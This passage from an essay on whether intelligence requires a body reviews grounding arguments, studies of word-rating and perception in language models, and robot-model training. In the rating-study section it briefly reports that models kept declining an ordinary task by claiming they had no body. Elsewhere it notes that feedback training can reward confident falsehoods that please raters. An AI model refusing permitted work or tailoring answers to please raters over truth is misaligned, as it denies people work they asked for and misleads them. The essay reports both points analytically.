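By the time of Samiei's experiment, the best models had largely overcome this. OpenAI's GPT-5 found both the objects and the rule in 22 of 24 trials when all the objects were needed, and in all 24 when one was enough. Among the people who chose their own tests, 34 of 51 succeeded when all the objects were needed, and 48 of 51 when one was enough. The weakest model, deepseek-chat, solved one of the 24 harder trials. Samiei and colleagues say that even strong models fall short of the best people, but they had selected those people for making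 no mistakes, so no model could have beaten them.

GPT-5's success shows that a system can experiment well by giving instructions in text. It doesn't prove that recordings are enough, because OpenAI also trained GPT-5 by reinforcement learning, in which a model tries things and gets rewards for what works. More recent tests are harder. In *CausaLab* (2026), a model gets measurements of imaginary crystals and can make a limited number of interventions. It then has to predict a property of a new crystal and state the causal structure behind it. *ACED-Bench* (2026) tests how models gather causal evidence and whether they act on it.

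### Scientists with severe impairments from infancy

If science needs interventions but scientists don't have to perform them with their own hands, people who have never been able to do laboratory work unaided should be able to become scientists. Stephen Hawking, the most famous paralysed scientist, is not evidence for this, because he walked, wrote and handled things normally until motor neurone disease began to affect him in early adulthood.

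Audrey Winkelsas is a better example. She has SMA type 2, diagnosed when she was seven months old. According to UM News' *Global Citizen Covets International Education* (2015), she studied biochemistry at the University of Miami and won a fellowship for a doctorate at the US National Institutes of Health and Oxford. There she studied her own disease. The International Biomedical Research Alliance's *Science Clear + Vivid* (2021) describes her working at the laboratory bench "aided by her mother". A less authoritative source, WOWs Still Being Celebrated's *Dr. Audrey Winkelsas*, reprints a film-maker's account that Winkelsas used her hands with difficulty and wrote her own notes, while her mother carried out the experiments under her direction.

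Winkelsas is the first author, with eleven co-authors, of *Targeting the 5′ untranslated region of SMN2 as a therapeutic strategy* (Winkelsas, Grunseich and colleagues, 2021), which investigates a way to get more protein from the backup gene that people with SMA depend on. It is hard to know how much of the study's design was hers, but her laboratory work is a clear case of a scientist choosing interventions that someone else physically carries out.

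Benjamin Lou also has SMA type 2. According to Cure SMA's *Community Spotlight*, he had weakness throughout his body from birth. In 23ABC's *Math wiz born with spinal muscular atrophy is now headed to MIT*, he explains that he has never stood or walked and needs help with every daily task, including eating. He studied mathematics and physics at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. In 2023 he finished in the top 70 of an international mathematics competition with 50,000 entrants, according to MDA Quest, and in 2025 he won a fellowship for doctoral study. The Hertz Foundation's *Benjamin Lou* describes his research on the mathematics of quantum mechanics and of precise measurement. This work is theoretical, so he doesn't need anyone to do experiments for him, though he relies on the results of other physicists' experiments.

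In *31 Days of SMA*, Lou (2022) calls not being able to run a marathon "one less distraction to worry about", but we can't tell from one man's view of his own life whether paralysis generally leaves people freer to learn.

Other cases are harder to use. MDA's *Profiles in STEM* describes Nikaela Losievski, who has SMA and was studying for a doctorate in neuroscience at Ohio State University. But some people with SMA learn to walk, so we can't tell from her diagnosis alone how much she could do as a child.

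This evidence comes from only two well-documented people, both with the same type of SMA. There are probably others, but few people with such severe impairments used to reach adulthood, and those who did needed a great deal of help to study. Winkelsas nearly lost her round-the-clock care before finishing her degree, because Florida's rules ended it at 21, and she got it back only after a petition. The two cases show that a person can become a scientist without ever having walked. They are much weaker evidence on whether someone could do so without handling anything as a baby, because type 2 SMA usually begins after babies have started handling objects.

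Intelligence tests can't fill this gap, because a child who takes Raven's matrices never has to decide what to find out next, which is a large part of science. The German adults with SMA who had qualified for university had presumably learned some science at school, but a school qualification doesn't test the ability to design experiments either.

Samiei's machine would be a more direct test, and researchers could easily adapt it for yes/no scanning. An examiner would point to each of the four objects, the child would signal whether to put it on the machine, and the examiner would then switch the machine on. There are 32 possible combinations of objects and rules. No test is guaranteed to rule out more than half of those that remain, so even a perfect experimenter would need about five tests. Adults who chose their own tests used about ten on average when all the objects were needed. At that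 rate, a child who answers once for each object would give about forty signals. If children with SMA type 1 did as well as healthy children who took the test the same way, that would be direct evidence that people can learn to design experiments with very little movement of their own.

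## What models trained on text know about the physical world

A child who tests Samiei's machine by yes/no scanning would hardly move, but she would see the machine switch on. A language model trained only on text has never seen anything. If it could learn what the physical world is like, that would be evidence that a machine needs neither perception nor action. Philosophers and cognitive scientists argued that this was impossible long before such models existed.

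### The grounding problem

In 1990 the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad asked how the symbols in a computer program could mean anything to the program itself, and not just to the people who use it. He imagined someone who knows no language trying to learn Chinese from a dictionary that defines Chinese words in Chinese. Each word she looks up leads only to other words she doesn't understand. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (Coelho Mollo and Millière, 2023) compares this to a merry-go-round. However long she continues, she never learns what any of the words refers to.

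Harnad thought symbols could get their meaning from the senses. According to *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023), he proposed that a system should first learn to tell things apart and identify them by perceiving them. This would ground a basic set of symbols, which the system could combine to build all the others. For example, someone who has seen horses and stripes can learn what a zebra is from a description.

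The computational linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller applied the problem to language models in 2020. In their thought experiment, two people on separate desert islands send each other messages through an undersea cable. A very clever octopus taps the cable, learns which messages tend to follow which, and starts answering in place of one of them. It makes convincing small talk, but when the other person writes that a bear is chasing her and asks how to make a weapon out of sticks, it can't give a useful answer because it has never come across a bear or a stick.

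The argument behind both stories goes roughly like this:

1. A word means something to a system only if the system has some connection to what the word stands for.
2. A model trained only on text has access to words and their relations to other words, and to nothing else.
3. Relations among words do not connect any of them to the world.
4. So words mean nothing to such a model.

Bender and Koller also predicted that a system trained only on the form of language would fail a sufficiently sensitive test of intelligence. Their own example no longer works as such a test, because current models give sensible advice about bears. This doesn't refute their argument, because the octopus had overheard only two people, whereas a language model has read a great deal by people who know about bears and may be repeating their advice.

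### Three replies

Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill rejected the first premise in 2022, arguing that a concept's meaning comes largely from its relations to other concepts, and that a model can recover these relations from text. This is plausible for a word like "unicorn", which has a meaning even though unicorns don't exist, but less plausible as an account of all words. Coelho Mollo and Millière object that any number of networks of concepts could be coherent, so something else has to determine which of them fits our world. If someone swapped "left" and "right" in everything ever written, the relations between words would stay the same, but the directions would all be wrong.

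Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that language models are connected to the world indirectly. They start from a view shared by many philosophers, that an inner state is about something if it meets two conditions. First, it must carry information about that thing through some chain of causes, as smoke carries information about fire, and the system must use this information. Second, it must have acquired the function of carrying the information, through evolution or learning, because otherwise it could never be wrong. A language model's states meet the first condition reasonably well through text, since people who write about fires have often seen one. For the second, Coelho Mollo and Millière rely mainly on training with human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and the model is adjusted to get better ratings.

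That last step is the weak one. Accurate answers often please raters, but training will also favour a confident falsehood if people rate it highly. The model may therefore acquire the function of pleasing its raters rather than that of tracking fires.

Their view implies that having a body would not be enough to solve the problem. They imagine a network trained on recordings of everything that millions of people had sensed and done. It would have far richer data than a language model but would still only be predicting the next piece of a recording. If prediction from other people's records can't give words meaning, adding records of their movements doesn't obviously help.

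In *Does Thought Require Sensory Grounding?*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2024) argues more generally that thinking does not require senses. He imagines a "pure thinker", a being that has never had any senses or mental imagery but can, for example, prove that there are infinitely many prime numbers. He reasons that we can conceive of such a being, that whatever we can conceive of is possible unless there is a specific reason to think otherwise, and that nobody has found a good enough reason in this case.

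The last premise is the easiest to doubt, as Chalmers partly acknowledges, because science might still discover that thinking depends on sensing in some way we can't see by reflecting on it. He concludes only that a pure thinker is possible, and he thinks a human with no working senses from birth would very likely never learn to think. Even if he is right, that wouldn't show how to build a pure thinker or whether training on text would work.

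Chalmers also accepts that a pure thinker would lack some concepts. It could not fully grasp sensory concepts such as "red" and "loud", bodily ones such as "walking" and "dancing", or perhaps space. If it could read and write, it could pick up the name "Obama" from people whose use of it goes back to the man himself, but the sensory and bodily gaps would remain. If language models are similar, they should be good at abstract concepts and worse at those that depend on the senses or the body, a prediction researchers can test.

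### Colours and directions

*Symbols and grounding in large language models* explains the reasoning behind such tests. If a model trained only on text represents a concept in measurably the same way as a model that has perceived examples of it, there is little reason to think perception matters for that concept.

Early results suggested that models can learn something about the physical world from text. Words for similar colours tend to turn up in similar sentences, so a model might learn from text alone that red is closer to orange than to green. In 2021 Abdou and colleagues found that language models represented colour words in a pattern resembling the way people see colours. In 2022 Roma Patel and Ellie Pavlick gave GPT-3 a few colour words with the numbers that computers use to display them, and it did well when asked for the numbers for other colours. They also drew simple maps out of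 text characters, showed GPT-3 examples of some directions, and tested it on others. It succeeded even when they rotated the maps, so it was probably not just remembering maps it had read.

The colour result is less secure, because the web has many tables of colour codes and GPT-3's training data may have included the answers. Both tests also gave the model a few examples linking words to colours or places. It may have learned from text how colours relate to one another, and how directions do, but needed the examples to orient the whole pattern. If so, Harnad was right that a system needs some links to the world, but a text-trained model may need far fewer than he supposed. The people blind from birth who can reproduce the colour wheel seem to be in a similar position.

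### How smelly is a flower?

Colours and directions have an unusually orderly structure. *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) reports a broader test, based on existing ratings of about 4,400 English words by thousands of people. Seven of the rating scales were fairly general, such as how pleasant or concrete a word is. Six measured how much people experience what the word refers to through a particular sense, and five measured how much they experience it through action with a particular body part, such as the hands or torso.

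Four models from 2023 rated the same words. GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM had learned from text, and GPT-4 and Google's Gemini from text and images. At first the models kept replying that they had no body and couldn't experience anything, so the researchers asked about the experiences of "human beings" instead. For each model and scale, they then checked whether the model's ratings agreed less with individual people's ratings than people's ratings agreed with each other.

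| Type of scale | Scales | Model as close to people as they are to each other | Number of these from GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **General** | 7 | 16 of 28 comparisons | 7 |
| **Senses** | 6 | 4 of 24 | 4 |
| **Parts of the body** | 5 | 2 of 20 | 2 |

This is the order we would expect from Chalmers's argument. Xu and colleagues had over 22,000 pairs of people to compare on each general scale, but only 105 on each sensory scale and 196 on each scale for parts of the body. Having fewer pairs makes it easier for a model to pass as human, yet the models did so less often on the sensory and body scales, so the drop is probably real.

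*Does Conceptual Representation Require Embodiment?* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the study, reported how closely the ratings from OpenAI's two models correlated with average human ratings. The median correlation for GPT-3.5 was 0.64 on the general scales and 0.35 on the scales for the senses and the body. For GPT-4, it was 0.77 and 0.57.

GPT-4 improved most over GPT-3.5 on scales related to vision. Its correlation with people on the visual scale was 0.76, compared with 0.27 for GPT-3.5. Across all 18 scales, the strength of a scale's relation to vision explained 70% of the variation in GPT-4's improvement over GPT-3.5, and 26% of the variation in Gemini's improvement over PaLM. Xu and colleagues take this as a sign that training on images helped.

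Learning from images may well have helped, but GPT-4 also differed from GPT-3.5 in many other ways that OpenAI has not disclosed. GPT-3.5 also had more room to improve on a scale where it scored 0.27 than on one like pleasantness, where it already scored about 0.9. Gemini, which had also learned from images, did not match people on any sensory scale.

The ratings for parts of the body were the worst. Xu and colleagues suggest that this is either because people seldom write about how they move or because one has to move to understand movement. Only the second explanation would support theories of embodied cognition.

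In *How does fine-tuning improve sensorimotor representations in large language models?*, Wu, Conde and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, further training on people's ratings of words. They then tested it on a separate set of English words, measuring whether the words it rated similarly were also the ones people rated similarly. The correlation rose from 0.19 before the extra training to 0.72 afterwards. Another version, given extra training only on Dutch ratings for the senses, still improved on English ratings for parts of the body, from 0.105 to 0.345, although its extra training included no ratings of movement.

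So a model can get much closer to human ratings of movement without moving. The improvement from sensory ratings alone suggests that the model already had some of the relevant information but had not been using it to answer this kind of question. But the model learned from other people's reports of their bodily experience, so the result doesn't show that a model could do this in a world where nobody had a body. Ciaccio and Rinaldi (2025), in *Refining the multimodality of semantic representations*, also ask how much sensory experience language already contains. If it contains a lot, a model trained on text is less cut off from the senses than the octopus story suggests.

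GPT-4o-mini can also process images, but before the extra training its visual ratings correlated at −0.08 with people's. This is another reason to doubt that training on images explains most of GPT-4's advantage.

More recent models do better, at least when researchers ask them directly. In *The Grounding Gap*, Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou (2026) had 21 models rate 751 nouns on 14 scales covering the senses, movement, emotion and other aspects of meaning. The best model's ratings had an average correlation of 0.76 with people's ratings, not far below the estimated maximum of 0.87. Larger models tended to do better.

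Chlapanis and colleagues found a much bigger difference between models and people when they asked the models to list whatever came to mind for abstract words such as "justice". They sorted the answers into types, such as feelings, things one can sense or do, and word associations, and compared how often each type came up for each word. No model's correlation with people was above 0.38, out of a possible 0.9 or more. The models gave more word associations than people did and mentioned feelings less. Larger models were no better, and the models resembled each other more than they resembled people.

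The lists show that models associate words differently from people, but not that models understand the words less well. Someone who thinks of courts when she hears "justice" may reason about it just as well as someone who thinks of being angry. The difference may also have causes other than the lack of a body. Models trained only to predict text were moderately closer to people than models that had been trained further to act as assistants, so the further training probably accounts for part of the gap.

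Ratings also leave out much of what people know about the physical world. A model could learn that people use their hands a lot with eggs without learning how an egg breaks.

### One child's view

Models like GPT-4 learn from far more text and images than any child encounters. In 2024 Wai Keen Vong and colleagues at New York University trained a neural network on data closer to a child's experience, using recordings from a small camera that a boy in Australia had worn on his head for a couple of hours a week between the ages of 6 and 25 months. They used 61 hours of the recordings, about 1% of his waking life, and trained the network to match the images with the words people were saying at the time.

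They then gave the network a word such as "ball" and four pictures taken from the recordings. It chose the right picture 62% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing. It was right 35% of the time with photographs of objects on a plain white background, which looked quite different from anything in the recordings. In 2025 Vong and Brenden Lake extended the work to recordings of all three children in the same collection, and again found that networks could learn to match words with objects.

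The network never moved a camera or reached for anything, so a learner can start to connect words with things by watching and listening. This is roughly the link that Harnad thought symbols needed. But matching the names of common objects with pictures is a small part of learning a language, and the network was not very good at it.

The boy, however, was acting. He turned his head towards what interested him, crawled over to things and picked them up, and his parents talked about what he was doing. When somebody said "ball", the camera was pointing at a ball partly because he had gone to get it. The learner was passively learning from data that someone else had produced by acting, as with the recordings of experiments that Lampinen and colleagues used.

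The study would be worth repeating with recordings from an infant with severe SMA, who can turn her head only a little and sees what others bring to her. If a network learned as much from her recordings as from those of a child who crawls, the boy's movements could not have made his recordings much more useful. If it learned less, the result would describe what paralysed infants miss more precisely than any current account, and it might suggest how their parents could help.

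### What models can do without a body

By the end of 2026, the best models could do mathematics that had defeated people for generations. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) mentions two examples. In September, OpenAI announced formally verified progress, made with AI, on the Navier–Stokes problem, which is about whether the equations for fluid flow always have well-behaved solutions. The other example, from November, is a reported formalisation of the generalised Riemann hypothesis in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. The original hypothesis, from 1859, is about how prime numbers are distributed.

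A machine without limbs can do mathematics at the highest level, so we no longer need to infer from paralysed people that this is possible. GPT-5's success with Samiei's machine suggests that a machine without limbs can also work out causes by experiment, if only in a simple case.

However, these results are not evidence that text alone is enough, because most of the leading models learn from images as well. Many of them can also act. They can run a program, read the error message and try again, which is a loop of action and feedback without physical movement. Ma and Narayanan would say that this loop is what matters. The achievements of 2026 are therefore evidence against the claim that intelligence requires a body, but they are barely relevant to whether it requires perception or some kind of action.

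There is a little evidence that images add less than one might think. Chalmers points out that OpenAI tested GPT-4 on law exams and similar tests with and without its ability to process images, and the scores were usually about the same. But these exams are mostly about words, and images may be more useful for physical tasks such as stacking boxes.

Mathematics is also the subject in which having a body should matter least, which is why Chalmers's pure thinker starts with arithmetic. Even the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations for fluid flow, is a mathematical question that someone could solve without being able to tell whether a full cup will spill.

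### Where models still fail

Kelly and colleagues, mostly at Google DeepMind, looked for questions that are easy for people and hard for models. One question shows a row of coffee mugs, and the task is to count those at the front that have no steam rising from them. The 544 questions are in 136 groups of four similar questions, and each of 18 models answered every question six times.

On a test designed to expose models' weaknesses, the five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try. Four people who tried one question from each group, with only pen and paper to help them, were right 91% of the time.

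The models' weakness was inconsistency. Kelly and colleagues also estimated how often a model would get all four questions in a group right four times in a row, and the average for the top five models was 86%. The researchers did not ask people to answer the same question repeatedly, so we don't know how consistent people would be.

About 73% of the wrong answers came from misperceiving an image. The model misjudged a position, direction or path in 31% of all wrong answers and miscounted in 23%. An AI model assigned these causes, but a second one attributed almost the same overall share to misperception. Of the wrong answers, 40% were only off by one or had only a single wrong element.

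People did worst on questions about mathematics and logic and best on questions about images, while the models showed the reverse pattern. More reasoning helped the models much less with images than with mathematics. When Kelly and colleagues reduced the amount of reasoning that Google's Gemini 4 Carbon did, its consistency score fell from 97.5% to 55.1% on mathematics and rule-following, but only from 69.9% to 66.8% on vision.

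The exam includes questions kept because earlier models got them wrong, and 58% of the final questions include an image, so its results don't show how common such errors are in everyday use. *HumanSightBench* (2026) is a useful check because its 2,876 questions were chosen for being easy for people. They range from reading text in pictures to tracking objects, and current models show consistent weaknesses on them too.

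### Missing action or missing perception?

Models may not misjudge positions and directions because they have never moved through a room, though Piaget might have explained it that way. The French toddlers with SMA had never crawled or walked either, and they understood "behind" as well as other children did. The models also commonly have trouble reading distorted letters, and it isn't obvious how moving around would help with that.

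The models are also improving quickly, which is hard to explain if their failures come from lacking a body. The table compares two recent pairs of models from OpenAI and Anthropic on how consistently they answered the questions in Kelly's exam.

| Type of question | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6.2 Astra | Claude Fable 5.1 | Claude Fable 5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Mathematics and rule-following** | 93% | 98% | 71% | 83% |
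| **Reasoning and language** | 89% | 89% | 82% | 83% |
| **Space and position** | 84% | 90% | 33% | 74% |
| **Vision** | 74% | 90% | 31% | 62% |

There were only 18 to 51 groups of questions of each type, so some of the smaller differences may be due to chance. But Claude Fable's scores for vision and space roughly doubled from one version to the next, and neither version has a body. The companies don't say exactly what they changed. Better training on images is a more likely explanation than anything to do with movement. If so, the earlier failures were due to poor perception.

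A narrower kind of action, choosing where to look, may still matter. When people count the mugs in a picture, they look from one to the next, and look again if they lose their place. The models in Kelly's exam got each image once and had no tools for zooming in on part of it. They could think for longer but could not look again, which may be why extra reasoning helped so little. If so, the models were limited by the lack of an ability that even severely paralysed infants usually have, since most of them can move their eyes.

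Researchers could test whether control over where to look matters by letting some models choose which parts of an image to enlarge and giving other models the same enlargements without the choice. If both groups improved equally, the problem would be that models don't see enough detail. If the models that chose did clearly better, control would matter too, as choosing the route did for the children in Foreman's wheelchair study.

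Some of the errors have nothing to do with action or perception. In 8% of wrong answers, the model accepted a false premise or solved the well-known version of a puzzle instead of the altered version it was given. A model trained on hundreds of copies of the usual answer may repeat it out of something like habit. People make such errors too. When asked about an event that never happened, three of the four people who answered named a real treaty.

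None of this is much evidence about physical intuition, which Ma and Narayanan concede may require a body. Only 16 of the 544 questions are about physical common sense, such as gravity or whether hidden objects still exist. The questions also have to be answered in words, and a person can know how to catch a falling cup without being able to say how fast it falls. In *Language writ large*, Harnad still maintains that language models completely lack sensorimotor grounding, and suggests that they do so well because of constraints in human language that appear at a very large scale. If he is right, a model that learned to move should do better than models trained only on text at tasks where knowing what people have written is not enough.

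## Whether training on physical action improves general ability

Harnad's prediction is easier to test than Piaget's. Researchers can take two identical copies of a model, train one of them on a robot's movements as well, and compare them on tasks that need no body. The equivalent experiment for Piaget would require raising two identical babies and letting only one of them move, which nobody can do. If acting on the world builds general intelligence in machines, the copy trained on movement should do better on the tasks that need no body.

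Researchers can also run the experiment in reverse, by adding text and pictures to a robot's training and testing whether it acts better. Robotics companies have good reason to try this because they have few recordings of robots but plenty of text and pictures.

### What a fair comparison holds fixed

A model given robot data on top of its usual training has also trained for longer and seen more video, so any improvement might have nothing to do with action. A fair comparison would train copies of one model with the same amount of computation and data, varying only what the data contains. Four copies would be enough to separate the main possibilities.

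| Extra training | What a gain over the row above would show |
|---|---|
| **More text and pictures** | – |
| **Video of a robot at work** | Watching physical events helps |
| **The same video, with a record of the robot's movements** | Knowing which movement led to each change helps |
| **Controlling the robot** | Choosing the movements helps |

All the video should come from the copy that controls the robot, so that every copy gets the same visual input, as the kittens did in Held and Hein's carousel experiment. The tests should include some unrelated to robots, such as mathematics, and some on physical prediction, such as which way a stack of boxes will fall. Training on action is most likely to help with physical prediction.

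### How a robot model works

Many of the newest robots run on a vision-language-action model, a neural network that takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs movement commands. Engineers usually start with a model already trained on pictures and text from the web, then train it further on recordings of robots.

*A Systematic Study of Data Modalities and Strategies for Co-training* (Lin, Arora and colleagues, 2026) describes a system from the Toyota Research Institute that controls two robot arms. PaliGemma 2, a Google model with three billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), condenses up to four camera images and an instruction into a list of numbers. Another network turns this list into the arms' next 16 movements, which take 1.6 seconds in total. Each movement sets where the grippers go, how they turn and how far they open.

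The network that produces the movements learns to do so by removing noise. Call the 16 movements in a recording *A*, and a set of random numbers of the same size *ε*. During training, the computer mixes the two:

*A*<sub>τ</sub> = τ*A* + (1 − τ)*ε*

Here τ is a number between 0 and 1. The network receives the mixture and learns to predict *A* − *ε*, the direction from the noise to the real movements. To control a robot, it starts with pure noise and takes small steps in the direction it predicts until the noise becomes a usable set of movements.

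The 523 hours of recordings came from people steering the arms by remote control. The network learned by imitating them and did not test movements of its own during training, so it belongs in the third row of the table, not the fourth. This distinction matters for the debate because a robot can have a body and still learn from people's actions rather than its own. Some robots do learn from their own actions. In November 2025, the company Physical Intelligence released π*0.6, a model that uses reinforcement learning to become faster and more reliable at real tasks.

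### Text and pictures help robots

Google researchers showed that a robot could benefit from data unrelated to robotics. *PaLM-E* (2023) describes a language model, extended to handle images and robot tasks, that could learn robot tasks from very few examples because of its other training. The model in *RT-2* (2023) output movements as text, so one network could both answer questions about pictures and control a robot arm. Training on web data made the model considerably better at handling unfamiliar situations.

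Lin and colleagues tested this kind of transfer more systematically. They trained 89 versions of their model, all starting from PaliGemma 2, and evaluated them in 58,000 simulated trials and 2,835 real ones. They trained the baseline version only on recordings of the robot it would control. For other versions, they added pictures with questions and answers, written descriptions of what a robot or person was doing in a video, or recordings of other robots.

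The extra data made no significant difference to tasks already in the recordings, but it helped with new ones. The version with all the useful kinds of data succeeded in 72.6% of simulated trials on tasks it had not learned, which Lin and colleagues describe as a 36.4% improvement over the baseline. These tasks were only moderately new, because the objects were familiar. A typical task was to put an apple and then a pear on a plate. But a real robot also got better at following instructions about objects missing from its own recordings.

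Some versions were trained in two stages, which took more computation, so the extra computation might explain part of their advantage. Lin and colleagues suspected this when they trained the model on coded summaries of the movements in videos. The codes seemed to help with new tasks when they had a separate training stage, but they made no difference when both versions being compared had plenty of data and computation. Pictures and text helped even when all the training took place in a single stage.

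The three most useful kinds of data all paired images with language. Written descriptions of people's movements helped the robot, but coded summaries of movements from many of the same videos did not. Having the robot write out what it was about to do before doing it didn't help either. So the language data probably helped more by teaching the model to recognise things and understand instructions than by letting it plan each movement in words. *GR-3 Technical Report* (2025) also credits pictures and text with helping a robot follow instructions about unfamiliar objects and ideas.

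By 2026, robots could cope with larger changes. Physical Intelligence's *π0.7* (2026) presents a model that recombines skills from different tasks, for example to use a new kitchen appliance. The model also folded T-shirts on an industrial robot for which the company had no recordings of folding. According to The Decoder's *Physical Intelligence shows robot model with LLM-like generalization, flaws included*, it succeeded 80% of the time, which the company says is as good as experienced human operators using that robot for the first time. The model probably learned to fold from recordings of other robots, not from text.

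π0.7 still needs a lot of help from people. BusinessGhana's *Physical Intelligence, a hot robotics startup, says its new robot brain* reports that in an early experiment with an air fryer it succeeded only 5% of the time. Researchers spent about half an hour improving the way they explained the task, and the success rate rose to 95%. The model could evidently produce the right movements all along, but it relied on a person to find the right words. It also can't make toast if someone just tells it to, although it can if someone talks it through the steps. In such cases, some of the planning is the person's.

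### Does acting help with anything else?

Some evidence that action helps machines in other ways comes from simulated bodies. In *Environmental drivers of systematicity and generalisation in a situated agent*, Hill, Lampinen and colleagues (2019) trained two nearly identical networks to recognise objects by colour and shape. One controlled an agent in a simulated three-dimensional room, which was given an instruction such as "find a red ball" and rewarded for bumping into the correct one of two objects. The other was given the same kind of instruction with a still picture of two objects, and had to answer whether the correct object was on the left or right. On combinations of colour and shape that neither network had trained on, the agent was correct every time and the other network 80% of the time.

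But as the agent moved, it also saw the objects from many angles and distances, while the other network saw one picture per instruction. Hill and colleagues compare this to data augmentation, in which engineers give a network many altered copies of each picture. They did not train another network that saw everything the agent saw but couldn't choose where to go, so the experiment had no equivalent of the carried kitten. It can't show whether the agent benefited from acting or just from having more views.

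Another of their experiments suggests that the explanation lies in what the agents saw. Agents learned to lift ten objects but to put only three of them on a bed, and then had to put the other seven there. All the agents could act, but they had different views of their surroundings.

| What the agent saw | Success with the other seven objects |
|---|---|
| **A flat grid from above, in a fixed position** | 40% |
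| **The same kind of grid, centred on the agent** | 60% |
| **A three-dimensional room, in first person** | 63% |

There were only five agents of each kind, so these figures are imprecise. Still, most of the improvement came from centring the view on the agent, which gave it no new ways to act. Like a crawling child, a paralysed child sees the world from her own position, though she can't change that position by herself.

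Experience with more objects helped too. Agents learned what "not" means from instructions such as "find something that is not a box". When tested with new objects, those that had learned with six objects were right 40% of the time, and those that had learned with 100 were right 78% of the time.

### Why robot training often damages language

Training models to control real robots has often made them worse at other tasks. *TwinBrainVLA* (2026) reports results on POPE, a test of whether a model can tell if a picture contains a particular object. Qwen3-VL's score fell from 88.87% to 0.04% after it was trained on robot recordings. The baseline version in Lin's study lost all ability to produce language.

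POPE asks yes-or-no questions, so a model that guessed would score far above zero. A score of 0.04% suggests that the model had stopped giving usable answers, not that it could no longer recognise a chair. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting. Training adjusts the same parameters that the model uses for language, so the model can lose its language ability if the new data doesn't also train it to use language well. These results therefore don't show that learning to move is bad for understanding.

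There are several ways to reduce the damage:

- **Use a bigger model.** The smallest version of PaLM-E, with 12 billion parameters, lost 87.3% of its performance at generating language. The largest, with 562 billion, lost 3.9%.
- **Describe the movements in words.** Hancock, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Actions as Language*, argue that models forget because robot data looks so different from the data they first learned from. Translating the movements into ordinary language let them train a robot model with only small changes to the original network, which avoided the problem.
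- **Merge two models.** *Bring Back Language to Actions* (2026) describes combining the parameters of a robot model with those of the model it came from, without training either again. Since the original model is one of the ingredients, this doesn't show that the robot model had kept its knowledge of language.
- **Keep training on pictures and text.** This worked for Lin and colleagues, but in *TwinBrainVLA* an equal mixture of robot data and questions about pictures did not prevent the loss. The two studies used different models and data, and it is unclear which difference mattered.

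Lin and colleagues tested whether training on physical action had improved their models' general abilities. They removed the part of each model that produces movements and gave the rest standard tests of visual understanding, spatial reasoning and planning. Extra training on pictures with questions and answers raised most scores above those of the original PaliGemma 2, especially for spatial reasoning. Adding only recordings of other robots did not raise them.

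The version trained with those recordings had no language data to preserve its language, so it may have been unable to express what it had learned. The result is therefore only weak evidence that learning to move does not improve spatial understanding. When Lin and colleagues added the different kinds of data one after another, with the recordings of other robots last, scores rose cumulatively. The recordings might therefore have helped when the model could still answer questions, although the later versions also had more data of every kind.

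The amount of action was also small. The recordings of all the robots total about 1,700 hours, roughly as long as a baby is awake in five months.

*Robot-R1* (2025) describes a different way to use such recordings. A model was given an image, reasoned in words about what would come next, and predicted the robot's next state instead of copying its movements. Reinforcement learning rewarded correct predictions. The model became better at a range of questions about physical tasks, whereas ordinary training on the right answers often made models worse at them. So recordings of action seem to contain information that helps with physical reasoning, and how a model learns from them makes a big difference. But the questions were about the kinds of things robots do, and the model never controlled the robot whose movements it predicted.

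None of these studies tests whether adding action data to otherwise equal training improves a model's reasoning on subjects unrelated to robots, or its prediction of physical events in general. They provide good evidence that text and pictures help robots, but no good evidence that moving a robot makes a model more generally intelligent. A modest benefit for physical reasoning remains quite possible.

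### Brooks and Moravec

Rodney Brooks would have expected the opposite. In 1991 he argued that researchers should build intelligence up from sensing and moving. He pointed out that evolution took about three billion years to get from single cells to insects, and less than half a billion from insects to people. He inferred that getting around in a changing world was the hard part, and that language and reasoning would be fairly simple to add afterwards.

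Brooks therefore built robots that behaved like insects. Each had several simple layers that connected its sensors to its motors, with no central planner or detailed internal model of the world. One layer might keep the robot from bumping into things, and another might make it wander. He added a new layer only when the earlier ones worked in the real world, because he thought a robot tested in a simplified world would fail outside it.

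Paolo, Gonzalez-Billandon and Kégl (2024) argue in *Position* that AI will become general only by interacting with the world, and they cite Brooks as an early advocate of this view. Part of their evidence is Held and Hein's kitten experiment, which they accept despite the later doubts about it. They also define embodiment so broadly that it covers an internet router that learns from the traffic passing through it. A language model that runs programs and learns from the errors might well count as embodied too. This definition makes their claim much easier to defend, but the claim no longer implies that AI needs robots.

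Another roboticist, Hans Moravec, observed in 1988 that it was fairly easy to get computers to match adults on intelligence tests or at checkers, but "difficult or impossible to give them the skills of a one-year-old" in perception and mobility (quoted in Martín-Martín, *Robotics*). This became known as Moravec's paradox. Like Brooks, he explained it by evolution. Our ancestors had hundreds of millions of years to get good at seeing and moving, but abstract thought is recent, so it seems hard only because we are not very good at it.

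Physical Intelligence's *Moravec's Paradox and the Robot Olympics* (2025) points out that language models can solve problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad but can't write down the answers with a pencil. Posa wrote in *Physical Learning for Robotics* (October 2025) that robots could not match even a toddler's dexterity, and that the gap between abstract AI and robots was widening.

Robots have improved a lot since then. In September 2025 the roboticist Benjie Holson set humanoid robots 15 household challenges and expected the challenges to take years. Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots* reports that the company Physical Intelligence completed 11 within months. Holson has since set harder ones, such as getting into a car and fastening the seat belt. He asks entrants for an uncut video, which proves that a robot can do a task once but not that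 it can do it reliably.

Success rates are more informative. In July 2026 Google DeepMind released Gemini Robotics 2, which can control a humanoid robot's whole body, including its fingers. Parada (2026), in *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots*, presents human-level dexterity as something the company is still working towards. eesel AI's *Gemini Robotics 2* quotes DeepMind's figures for individual tasks. Gemini Robotics 2.5 followed in November, and a Chinese news report, 智东西's *谷歌端出最强机器人VLA！奔驰车间实测，干活成功率96%* (2026), compares it with an earlier model.

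| Task | Model | Success rate | Earlier model |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Precise insertion with a two-fingered gripper** | Gemini Robotics 2 | 89.6% | – |
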